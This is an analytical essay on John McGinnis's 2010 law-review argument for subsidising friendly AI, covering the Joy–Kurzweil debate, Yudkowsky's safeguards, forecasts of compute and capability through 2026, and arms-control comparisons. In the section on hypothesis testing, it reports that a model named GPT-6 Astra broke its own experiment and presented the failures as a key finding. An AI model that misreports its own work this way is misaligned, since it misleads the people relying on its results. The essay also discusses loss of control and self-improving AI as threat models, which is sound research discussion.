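# John McGinnis's "Accelerating AI" (2010): the case for subsidizing friendly AI instead of regulating it

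## The debate over dangerous AI before 2010

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the American law professor John O. McGinnis argued that banning artificial intelligence or heavily regulating it would fail and would give an advantage to the worst governments in the world. He wanted the United States to fund civilian research into "friendly AI" instead, meaning AI that does not endanger people. He thought this research would make dangerous machines less likely, and that the resulting machines would help governments foresee the effects of other new technologies.

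McGinnis came to the subject from constitutional law. From 1985 to 1991 he worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that advises the executive branch on what the law permits, and by 2010 he held a chair at Northwestern University's law school. He also co-taught a seminar, Law and Accelerating Technology, with Michael Abramowicz, another law professor. In the essay's footnotes, he cites his 1997 article on evolution and constitutions in support of his claim that machines need not share human selfishness, and a 2007 article he wrote with Ilya Somin in support of his trust in the United States to keep world peace.

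The *Northwestern University Law Review* published McGinnis's essay on 19 April 2010 in its online companion, the *Colloquy* (volume 104, pages 366 to 381). Later citations also list a printed version in the review itself (volume 104, number 3, pages 1253 to 1270).

Lawyers had written very little about AI of this kind. McGinnis noted this in a footnote and cited a single legal article on AI, Lawrence Solum's "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992), which considers whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another's benefit. That question concerns a machine's legal standing, and it did not help McGinnis work out what a state should do about AI research. The people he argued against and drew on for support were engineers and futurists.

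McGinnis was writing about "strong AI", by which he meant machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. Later writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Philosophers often use "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, but McGinnis was referring only to ability. He sorted public worry about AI into two fears, that machines will escape human control and that people will use them to fight more destructive wars. He thought both were "overblown".

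### Joy, Kurzweil and relinquishment

McGinnis named as his opponent Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He dated his unease to an evening in autumn 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue in a hotel bar that humans would become robots or merge with them. A year and a half later, he explained his concerns in a long article in *Wired* magazine.

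In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped together genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of atoms. He argued that the products of all three can copy themselves, so a robot or microbe can multiply out of anyone's control, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies would require mostly knowledge, which put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. Joy expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and thought it would be a small step from there to robots that make improved copies of themselves.

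He then considered ways to avoid the danger. He thought that settling other planets would leave most people behind, and that defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, would be about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, meaning that people should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of knowledge that leads to them.

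Joy cited as a precedent the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries, on the reasoning that such weapons are hard to create the first time but easy to copy afterwards. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police, because companies were developing them for sale and civilian work was hard to separate from military work. Verifying compliance would require something like the regime for biological weapons on an unprecedented scale, with inspections online and at physical sites, new protection for trade secrets, and an ethical oath for scientists. People would lose some privacy. He still called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one".

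McGinnis defined relinquishment more narrowly and more harshly than Joy, as "the abandonment of technologies that can lead to strong AI". Joy had spoken of limits, and AI was one of his three targets. McGinnis's account of the fear itself fits Joy even less well. He opened by saying that the existential fear rests on a mistaken belief that strong AI will necessarily reflect human malevolence, which describes science fiction villains better than it describes Joy's concerns. Joy was most troubled by a passage he had found in a book by Kurzweil, which turned out to come from the manifesto of the bomber Theodore Kaczynski. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complex that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to squeeze humans out through ordinary economic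 competition, much as northern mammals displaced the marsupials of South America. Neither scenario requires malevolent machines, so this argument does not answer them. McGinnis did discuss machines that are merely indifferent to people, but only later in the essay and more briefly.

Kurzweil drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the book of his that McGinnis relied on, he looked forward to very high incomes and very long, perhaps indefinite, lives within about fifty years. The "singularity" is the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to follow. Kurzweil also saw danger, and Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". In *Promise and Peril*, a reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) held that the developments were inevitable and asked for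 ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

McGinnis argued that because Joy, the leading pessimist, and Kurzweil, the leading optimist, agreed that very capable machines were coming, law and policy should consider the possibility whichever of them was right about the outcome. This is a fair reason to take up the subject, but their agreement is weak evidence for the forecast, since Joy said he had taken the prospect seriously partly because he trusted Kurzweil.

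### Two meanings of friendly AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a different answer to the danger. Its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building the machines but designing their goals to make them benevolent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the plan at nearly book length.

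He defined friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. This is demanding because an AI able to improve itself might quickly surpass human intelligence and keep improving, so its friendliness has to survive any increase in its intelligence. Designers therefore should not rely on the system being too unintelligent to cause harm, or on feeding it false beliefs, and they should assume they cannot restrain it by force.

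Under one of Yudkowsky's proposed safeguards, an AI that rewrites itself would count the improvements it had made while no programmer was watching. Past 50,000, it would drop any activity whose only purpose was further growth and send for the programmers. Past 51,000, it would suspend itself until they arrived. Yudkowsky noted that an AI that really understood why it should pause would probably be safe enough not to need the pause. He thought the rule could still be useful for a less developed system that knew it was fallible and could at least represent the reason for a request to slow down.

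*What is Friendly AI?*, a shorter introduction also from 2001, describes a friendly AI more plainly as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

McGinnis borrowed the term "friendly AI" but defined it less demandingly. In a note on his first page, he summarized the Institute's aim as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Yudkowsky had offered those words only as one component of a quick summary for human listeners, and added that he had still not answered what friendly behavior is. McGinnis then suggested "an even weaker definition", on which AI must not harm humans or limit their freedom, whether through malevolence or stupidity. In another note ten pages later, he changed the wording again, to human-like cognitive capacity that "will not autonomously decide to harm humans".

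These two definitions are not equivalent. Suppose an AI that runs a power grid misjudges demand and cuts off a hospital. It fails McGinnis's earlier test because it harmed people through stupidity, but passes the later one because it never decided to harm anyone. He did not choose between them, although preventing hostile decisions would be a smaller task for a research program than preventing harmful mistakes. Unlike the Institute's definition, neither version requires the machine to do any good.

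McGinnis and the Singularity Institute both distrusted regulation. The table of contents of the Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard criticized the Institute's position in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He quoted its prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" and called its neglect of the political process a fundamental error. McGinnis disagreed with the Institute about public funding, because he read it as wanting government to stay out altogether.

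His plan also resembles differential technological development, a more general strategy that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential risks* (Bostrom, 2002). The strategy is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. For example, a vaccine is far more useful if it exists before an engineered virus than if it arrives a year later. A government can change the order in which technologies arrive without stopping any of them for good.

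McGinnis did not cite Bostrom, but he shared part of the strategy. He wanted to speed up friendly AI so that it would have a head start over less friendly kinds, though he did not propose slowing the others. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom favored some technologies partly because they would make necessary regulation easier to enforce, and he wanted security policy to move gradually from "unilateral strength" toward an integrated international system. McGinnis, by contrast, thought such a system could not work for AI and preferred an American lead.

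### The press and the AI researchers in 2009

Two articles in *The New York Times* by the reporter John Markoff were the immediate prompt for the essay. "The Coming Superbrain", of 23 May 2009, discussed the prospect of machines equaling and then surpassing human intelligence. McGinnis described the other, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", of 25 July, as a discussion of computer-driven warfare, and used it as his example of the fear about AI's military use.

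That description is misleading. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the people involved, wrote about the July article within the week in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). He described the article as a front-page report on a panel of AI researchers who had met to consider the long-term future of their field, and he thought it read a bit like bad science fiction.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had set up the panel in 2008 under its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chair. AAAI lists 25 members and dates their meeting at Asilomar, California, to 21 and 22 February 2009. The site was chosen to recall the 1975 meeting there, where molecular biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. The biologists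 had met during a moratorium on their own research, but the AI researchers saw no comparable urgency, and some openly called progress in their field disappointing.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) presented the panel's interim findings in August 2009, eight months before McGinnis's essay. The panel was skeptical overall of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control. It wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were. It still saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, and some members wanted better definitions of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely one was. The report mentions weapons once, as an example of the high-stakes decisions that machines might make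 or advise on. A subgroup on law and ethics looked at who should pay when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen damage, and saw value in involving legal scholars.

McGinnis cited the newspaper article but none of these findings, which would have helped and hurt his case about equally. Leading researchers called for more work on safe behavior and did not call for restrictions, which would have supported his proposal for grants. But they also doubted that machines would escape human control at all, and a reader who shared that doubt would see little reason to spend public money on the problem.

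The panelists were less united than the summary suggests. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on pace and control, told Fortnow that machines would definitely outthink humans eventually, and that it could happen within a couple of decades. Opinion in the field later shifted toward his view. Selman recalled in his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. He said that five years afterwards a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

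## The essay's forecast of machine intelligence and how it turned out

McGinnis was writing for lawyers, who in 2010 had little reason to take thinking machines seriously, and he reminded them that travel to the moon had once been science fiction too. His case for the possibility of strong AI had three premises: thinking does not require a brain, computer hardware will match the brain's capacity, and programmers will develop software that uses that capacity. He argued only that the prospect was "quite plausible" and did not try to prove that strong AI would arrive. He also made or borrowed several forecasts with specific dates, some of which have now passed.

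### Whether thinking requires a brain

Functionalism is the view that something is a thought because of what it does, such as drawing a conclusion from evidence, and not because of what it is made of. If so, electronic circuits could think as well as neurons do. McGinnis tied this view to AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 claim that a physical system of symbols is "capable of intelligent action".

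The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with written directions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the directions to send back sensible answers. Because the man still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that a computer manipulating symbols understands nothing either. McGinnis replied, citing Daniel Dennett, that the man and the directions together do understand Chinese. He thought Searle was assuming that only the man could understand.

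Searle had already answered this reply in the 1980 article that McGinnis cited. He argued that if the man memorizes the directions and does all the work in his head, he becomes the whole system but still does not understand Chinese. McGinnis did not discuss this answer, but his argument did not need to rebut it. Searle's example assumes that the room gives good answers, and the essay defines strong AI by ability, so a machine that solves problems without understanding them could still help or endanger a government.

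Newell and Simon's claim is narrower than functionalism and fits today's AI less well. It concerned programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, which store what they have learned as a vast collection of numbers that no programmer chose. The networks' abilities are good evidence that intelligent behavior does not require a brain, but weak evidence that it comes from the kind of program Newell and Simon wrote.

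### The arithmetic of Moore's law

McGinnis based his hardware forecast on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Citing Hans Moravec, he expected computers to be about a million times more powerful in thirty years.

Moore's law yields that millionfold gain only if the doubling time stays at eighteen months, the fast end of the range, for the whole thirty years. That allows twenty doublings, and 2^20 is about 1,050,000. A two-year doubling time allows only fifteen doublings, for a gain of about 33,000-fold (2^15), which is smaller by a factor of 32.

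Another of his figures implies a doubling time at the fast end of the range. He repeated Kurzweil's claim that a cell phone was a thousand times more powerful and a million times cheaper than all the computers MIT had in 1965. That is a billionfold gain in power per dollar, or about thirty doublings. Kurzweil was writing in 2008, so each doubling took about seventeen months. But McGinnis treated growth in power per dollar as if it were Moore's law, which concerns only the number of transistors. Power per dollar also depends on prices, clock speeds and chip design.

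McGinnis took his forecast that Moore's law would last until at least 2029 from a 2008 interview with Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, whose headline quoted him as seeing "no end in sight". In December 2023 Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, said that transistor counts were taking closer to three years to double. At that pace, thirty years would bring ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain. The forecast has already failed by the essay's own definition of Moore's law, which requires a doubling at least every two years. A more generous reader could wait until 2029 to judge it, since transistor counts are still rising.

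Growth in computing power per dollar has held up better, at least for AI chips. According to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Thirty years at that rate would multiply it by about 160,000, which lies between the two results above. But three years is a short record from which to project thirty, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

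### The other dated forecasts

McGinnis expected a computer to match the human brain in hardware capacity between 2025 and 2030, a range he took from Kurzweil. Judging this forecast depends on how much computing a brain does, and estimates vary enormously. Kurzweil used a figure of 10^16 calculations per second. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied the question for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed.

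Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the reduced precision common in AI work. One H100 meets Carlsmith's more likely figure, and ten meet Kurzweil's. The largest data center known to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second, which exceeds even Carlsmith's upper figure. So the forecast came true, and early by most estimates.

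He also reported that computers were expected to generate testable hypotheses by 2020. In April 2009, a year before the essay came out, Ross King and colleagues described in *Science* a laboratory robot that already did this. The robot, named Adam, proposed which yeast genes were responsible for particular enzymes and then ran experiments to check its proposals. McGinnis hoped computers would go further and draw competing explanations of social trends from data, so that society would not depend only on the ingenuity of researchers.

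Current models can suggest hypotheses on almost any subject, but they are worse at testing them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their group's daily work. The models came up with promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

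McGinnis wrote that unmanned aircraft might make up the majority of American military aircraft by 2020. He based this on a 2005 newspaper article and the growth of the Predator fleet from 10 in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007. In January 2012 the Congressional Research Service reported that just under a third of the military's aircraft were unmanned. Most of these were Ravens, small planes that a soldier launches by hand. Around 2020 the Pentagon had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft and roughly 13,000 crewed ones. The forecast was slightly too high if all unmanned aircraft are counted, and far too high if Ravens and similar craft are excluded.

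The essay's other military forecast was that robots might do most of the fighting in wars twenty or twenty-five years later, between 2030 and 2035. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research body, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged and destroyed in Ukraine. Infantry still held the ground, and people steered most of the drones, but McGinnis counted the Predator, which a pilot flies remotely, as a robot. If such drones count, his forecast looks likely to come true on time.

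### The route through data and money

McGinnis had the most trouble supporting his premise about software. Critics said AI had little to show for fifty years of work. In response, he pointed to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and the driverless cars that had navigated city traffic in a 2007 contest. He conceded that chess is a completely formal system and that driving poses a limited set of problems, but thought it natural for AI to master predictable settings before less predictable ones. He also cited *The Economist* for the view that better algorithms had mattered as much as Moore's law for decades.

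Progress came in roughly the order McGinnis expected, but he did not foresee how developers would achieve it. He wrote of programmers who would "provide" software able to understand the complex realities that human thought captures. Programmers never managed to write such software directly. Instead, they wrote general learning procedures that adjusted neural networks to fit enormous quantities of text and other data. Networks with more data and more compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems) generally performed better, so developers could solve much of the software problem by buying enough hardware.

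Progress also depended on better methods. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of ability, and the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way.

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six, according to Epoch AI. At a fivefold rate, the millionfold increase that McGinnis expected over thirty years takes less than nine. The growth came mainly from companies spending more, as chips improved much more slowly. Epoch AI finds that training costs have multiplied by about 3.5 each year, while the performance each dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.49. Together, these figures give growth of about 5.2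 times a year, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth, though this division is rough because the two trends do not cover exactly the same years.

Developers spent the money on more chips and on running them for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This source of growth may soon run out, because runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and the trend would reach that limit around 2027.

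Brain-level hardware is a poor guide to when brain-level ability will arrive. Kurzweil estimated the hardware needed to run something like a human mind, but training one by current methods takes vastly more computation. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, that of xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A single H100 chip running at full speed would need about 16,000 years to do that many. Strong AI may still arrive within Kurzweil's range of 2025 to 2030, but if it does, much of the reason will be that companies were willing to spend far more than he or McGinnis had reason to expect.

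Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Across the industry, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI expects growth at the top companies to slow once they use most of the world's AI compute, unless chip production speeds up dramatically. Private companies have paid for most of the growth in AI, so the moon landing, which McGinnis credited to "a single government program", is a poor parallel for how AI developed. The expense also makes large training projects easier for governments to notice, which matters for his claim that nobody could police a ban.

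### How close AI was to strong AI in late 2026

The essay defines strong AI but gives no test for it. Researchers have since built several, and the results depend heavily on the kind of work each test measures.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their coauthors (2025) timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For the best models in March 2025, that length was about 50 minutes of human work, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

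*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this work in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

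A likely reason is the way models are trained. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward, because nobody will know for months whether it was good.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tested models on its own work. Hong and colleagues graded the output against the standard they would apply to an employee, and in October 2026 the two best models met 65% of it on average. These models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 put so much into the chart that it was hard to read. But Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because the same model usually got it right on the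 first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Three weeks later, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's benchmark index.

Commentators disagree about how capable AI has become. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Anthropic's newest models "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times the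 length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's.

Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary work, but it does not count against the essay's much weaker claim. A single model can now write software, analyze data and propose research, and the remaining dispute is about how reliably it does so. McGinnis was right that strong AI was plausible, and he said so when a panel of leading researchers was telling the public not to worry about its more radical consequences.

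### Machines that improve machines

McGinnis wrote that people "generally conceded" that strong AI, once it existed, would soon surpass human abilities. This was too strong, since the AAAI panel had doubted that claim the year before. McGinnis cited the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, which would in turn design better ones. McGinnis added that machines could share information with each other more easily than people can.

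The first substantial evidence on the question dates from November 2026. A team from METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, where it had access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate.

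If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, and that AI assistance mainly speeds up the improvement of methods. If methods used to supply half of the progress, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double while compute grows as before. If they used to supply two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

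Better methods require researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times the labor. Cotra estimated four to nine times, to allow for uncertainty about the overall speed-up. She then raised her guess to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

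The process might not run away as Good expected, because in Cotra's model each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra still thought the gains could compound very quickly, and her naive extrapolation put superintelligence within a year. That depends on whether AI's usefulness to researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, and one year of partly redacted data is not enough to tell. But the speed-up has begun with machines that still fail at much ordinary office work, whereas Good and McGinnis both expected it to come after machines were at least as capable as people.

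### How much of the policy depends on the forecast

McGinnis avoided making his whole argument depend on strong AI. His case against bans assumes only that computing is valuable to armies and companies, which was already true in 2010. His hope that AI would help governments understand social trends does not require strong AI either. He wrote that lesser systems could offer useful insights, and that even strong AI would not have to predict the future precisely, as long as it could identify unexpected possibilities and roughly how likely they were.

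The usefulness of weak AI, however, is a reason to support AI research in general. It is a poor reason to fund friendly AI in particular, because a program that only forecasts harvests has no means of acting against people. McGinnis's case for funding friendly AI requires strong AI to be a real possibility, though not necessarily a likely one. A small research program costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, so even a modest chance of dangerous machines could justify the expense.

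Other parts of the plan depend on when and how strong AI arrives. McGinnis wanted the friendly systems to keep "a head start in calculating power" over the others, and he wanted the program to start small and grow once it had shown results. Both ideas made sense if AI research was cheap. By 2026, a lead in calculating power meant outspending companies that each paid billions of dollars a quarter for compute, which no modest grant program could do. Starting small also takes time. A program started in 2010 would have had more than a decade to show results before models could speed up their own development, but one started in the mid-2020s would have had a year or two.

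## Why the essay held that bans and regulation would fail

McGinnis gave Part III of his essay the title "The Futility of the Relinquishment of AI and the Prohibition of Battlefield Robots". It fills less than two pages. Anyone who wants to stop AI, or only its use in weapons, has to turn that wish into specific legal prohibitions, and he argued that these were certain to be ineffective. His reasoning has six steps:

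1. Computing power is essential to military strength, so no state is likely to give up AI on its own.
2. If the United States did so anyway, rogue states would have more to gain from developing AI, and the world would lose the protection of the country best placed to keep the peace.
3. The only realistic alternative is a global agreement, which would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament.
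4. Cheating would be even harder to detect than it is with nuclear weapons, because there are many routes to strong AI and the research needs little money or equipment.
5. A government would have trouble enforcing a ban even on its own residents, because the research is easy to carry out and profitable.
6. Bans and treaties would therefore fail, and the United States should not pursue them.

To show how much armies depend on computing, McGinnis noted that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was spending billions of dollars on projects that needed ever more computing power. He treated giving up AI as giving up the technology that makes computers more powerful. This overstates what a state would have to give up, since it could keep building faster computers and forbid only certain kinds of research.

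McGinnis bases his trust in American power on incentives. A rich trading nation gains more than others from world peace, so it has a reason to take on the burden of keeping it. A reader who doubts this can still accept most of the argument, because it applies to other governments too. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to conclude that China must not stop developing AI either. If every government finds the argument convincing, none will hold back, even if all would be safer if they all did.

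### The comparison with nuclear weapons

McGinnis thought a treaty on AI would meet the same "insuperable obstacles" as nuclear disarmament. Hostile governments want nuclear weapons for strength and prestige, and recent dealings with Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to dissuade them. He added that international institutions could not verify a ban on making such weapons.

This claim was too broad. The START treaty limited the missiles and bombers of the United States and Russia and counted each one as carrying a set number of warheads. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Since the Cold War* (2009), its elaborate verification scheme worked and gave the United States excellent experience in inspecting missiles and warheads on site. The two countries signed a successor treaty on 8 April 2010, eleven days before McGinnis's essay came out. But START covered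 the declared weapons of two governments that wanted the treaty, and a hidden program in a hostile country is much harder to inspect.

Even so, hidden programs have often come to light. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant near Qom. By then North Korea had announced two nuclear tests. Other governments knew a good deal about both programs but could not make either country stop. McGinnis's examples therefore show the difficulty of enforcing a ban more than that of verifying one.

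McGinnis also judged arms control by whether it stops everyone. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and South Africa dismantled its own. An agreement that some states evade can still delay the spread of a technology, which would be valuable if safety research needed the time.

McGinnis overlooked a stronger example for his case, the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. Joy had cited biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishment, but the treaty provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program for years after signing it. A biological weapons laboratory can be small and look like a civilian one, so it resembles an AI project more closely than a uranium plant does.

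McGinnis wrote that AI research "can be done in a garage" or by institutions no richer than colleges, whereas building a nuclear bomb takes the resources of a state. He also thought researchers would probably discover new routes to strong AI, so inspectors would not know what to look for. His description of the resources needed for research was fair in 2010. Two years later, Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, used two gaming graphics cards in a bedroom to train the neural network that set off the boom in deep learning. The description does not fit the leading systems of 2026, which need enormous data centers, although cheap research can still produce important ideas.

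The garage claim also fits poorly with McGinnis's plan, in which friendly systems keep a lead in calculating power. That lead protects people only if calculating power matters, in which case the most dangerous projects need a lot of hardware, and a government can look for it. A lead in hardware offers no protection if a clever rival in a garage can do without it.

Moore's law partly supports the claim that a ban would fail, because a machine that fills a building in one decade may fit in a garage two decades later. A ban would then become harder to enforce over time, but it could still work for those two decades. McGinnis limited his conclusion to "current technology and current geopolitics", which leaves open whether better monitoring could change it.

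### The scientists' oath

Joy suggested that scientists and engineers adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. McGinnis described it as a promise not to do research that could lead to AI able to displace the human race, and called it Joy's principal idea for carrying out relinquishment. That understates Joy's proposal, which also called for inspections.

McGinnis had four objections to the oath. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's forecast. Governments would not let their scientists keep it, because they needed advances in computing for defense. Even without that pressure, scientists would break it for the large rewards in private industry. And those who wanted to keep it would not know how, because it is hard to predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run.

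The difficulty of prediction is the most serious of these problems. Engineers who designed graphics chips for video games in the early 2000s had little reason to think they were working on AI, so an oath about AI would not have stopped them. Their chips later made it practical to train large neural networks. An oath could still apply to the last stages of the work, when developers know what they are trying to build. By the 2020s, several companies openly said they were trying to build AGI.

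The other objections show that many people would ignore a voluntary oath, which is a reason to make it compulsory. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposed doing this by requiring engineers to hold a license to build commercial AI products. To get a license, they would complete standardized training and show that they were competent. They would then have to follow technical and ethical standards that the profession helped to write, and could lose the license if they fell below a minimum standard of care.

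Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for hospitals within months of the outbreak of COVID-19, some in four weeks or less. Later studies found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for real patients. Under Sharma's scheme such errors would be malpractice.

A compulsory license overcomes two of McGinnis's objections. Engineers who reject the terms cannot practice, and the risk of losing their livelihood offsets the reward for breaking the rules. But it does not restrain a government that wants its engineers to build weapons, or help a researcher foresee where basic work will lead. Sharma was also concerned with a different danger, the errors, bias and manipulation in products already on sale. Like McGinnis, she doubted that government had the expertise to solve the problem alone, but she concluded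 that engineers should police themselves with legal backing.

### A two-state example

McGinnis's reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, though he used no formal model. Suppose that two states each decide whether to race for strong AI or hold back. The table gives invented scores for one state, where higher is better. The other state faces the same choices and scores.

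| What is at stake | Races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power only | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Power, with a risk of catastrophe for both | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If only power is at stake, a state always does better by racing. It scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

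Verification alone does not help here, because a state still does better by racing even when it is certain that its rival is holding back. An agreement would also need a penalty that lowers a cheater's payoff by more than 1 point on average. A 2-point penalty would be enough if inspectors caught cheating more than half the time.

McGinnis also claimed that American restraint would increase a rogue state's incentive to develop AI. With these scores, restraint would not change that incentive, because a state gains 1 point by racing whatever its rival does. The claim requires a higher score for racing alone. If that outcome scored 5, a state would gain 2 points by racing when its rival held back, but still only 1 when its rival raced. The higher score is plausible if a sole winner could dominate everyone else.

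The choice changes if a race could end in catastrophe for both states. Holding back together now scores 3, and racing alone scores 2. Holding back alone is still the worst outcome, because the state has no chance of winning and is exposed to the other's accidents.

A state's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, holding back scores 3*p* on average, and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. Verification can be enough in this case, because each state wants to hold back once it can see that the other is doing so.

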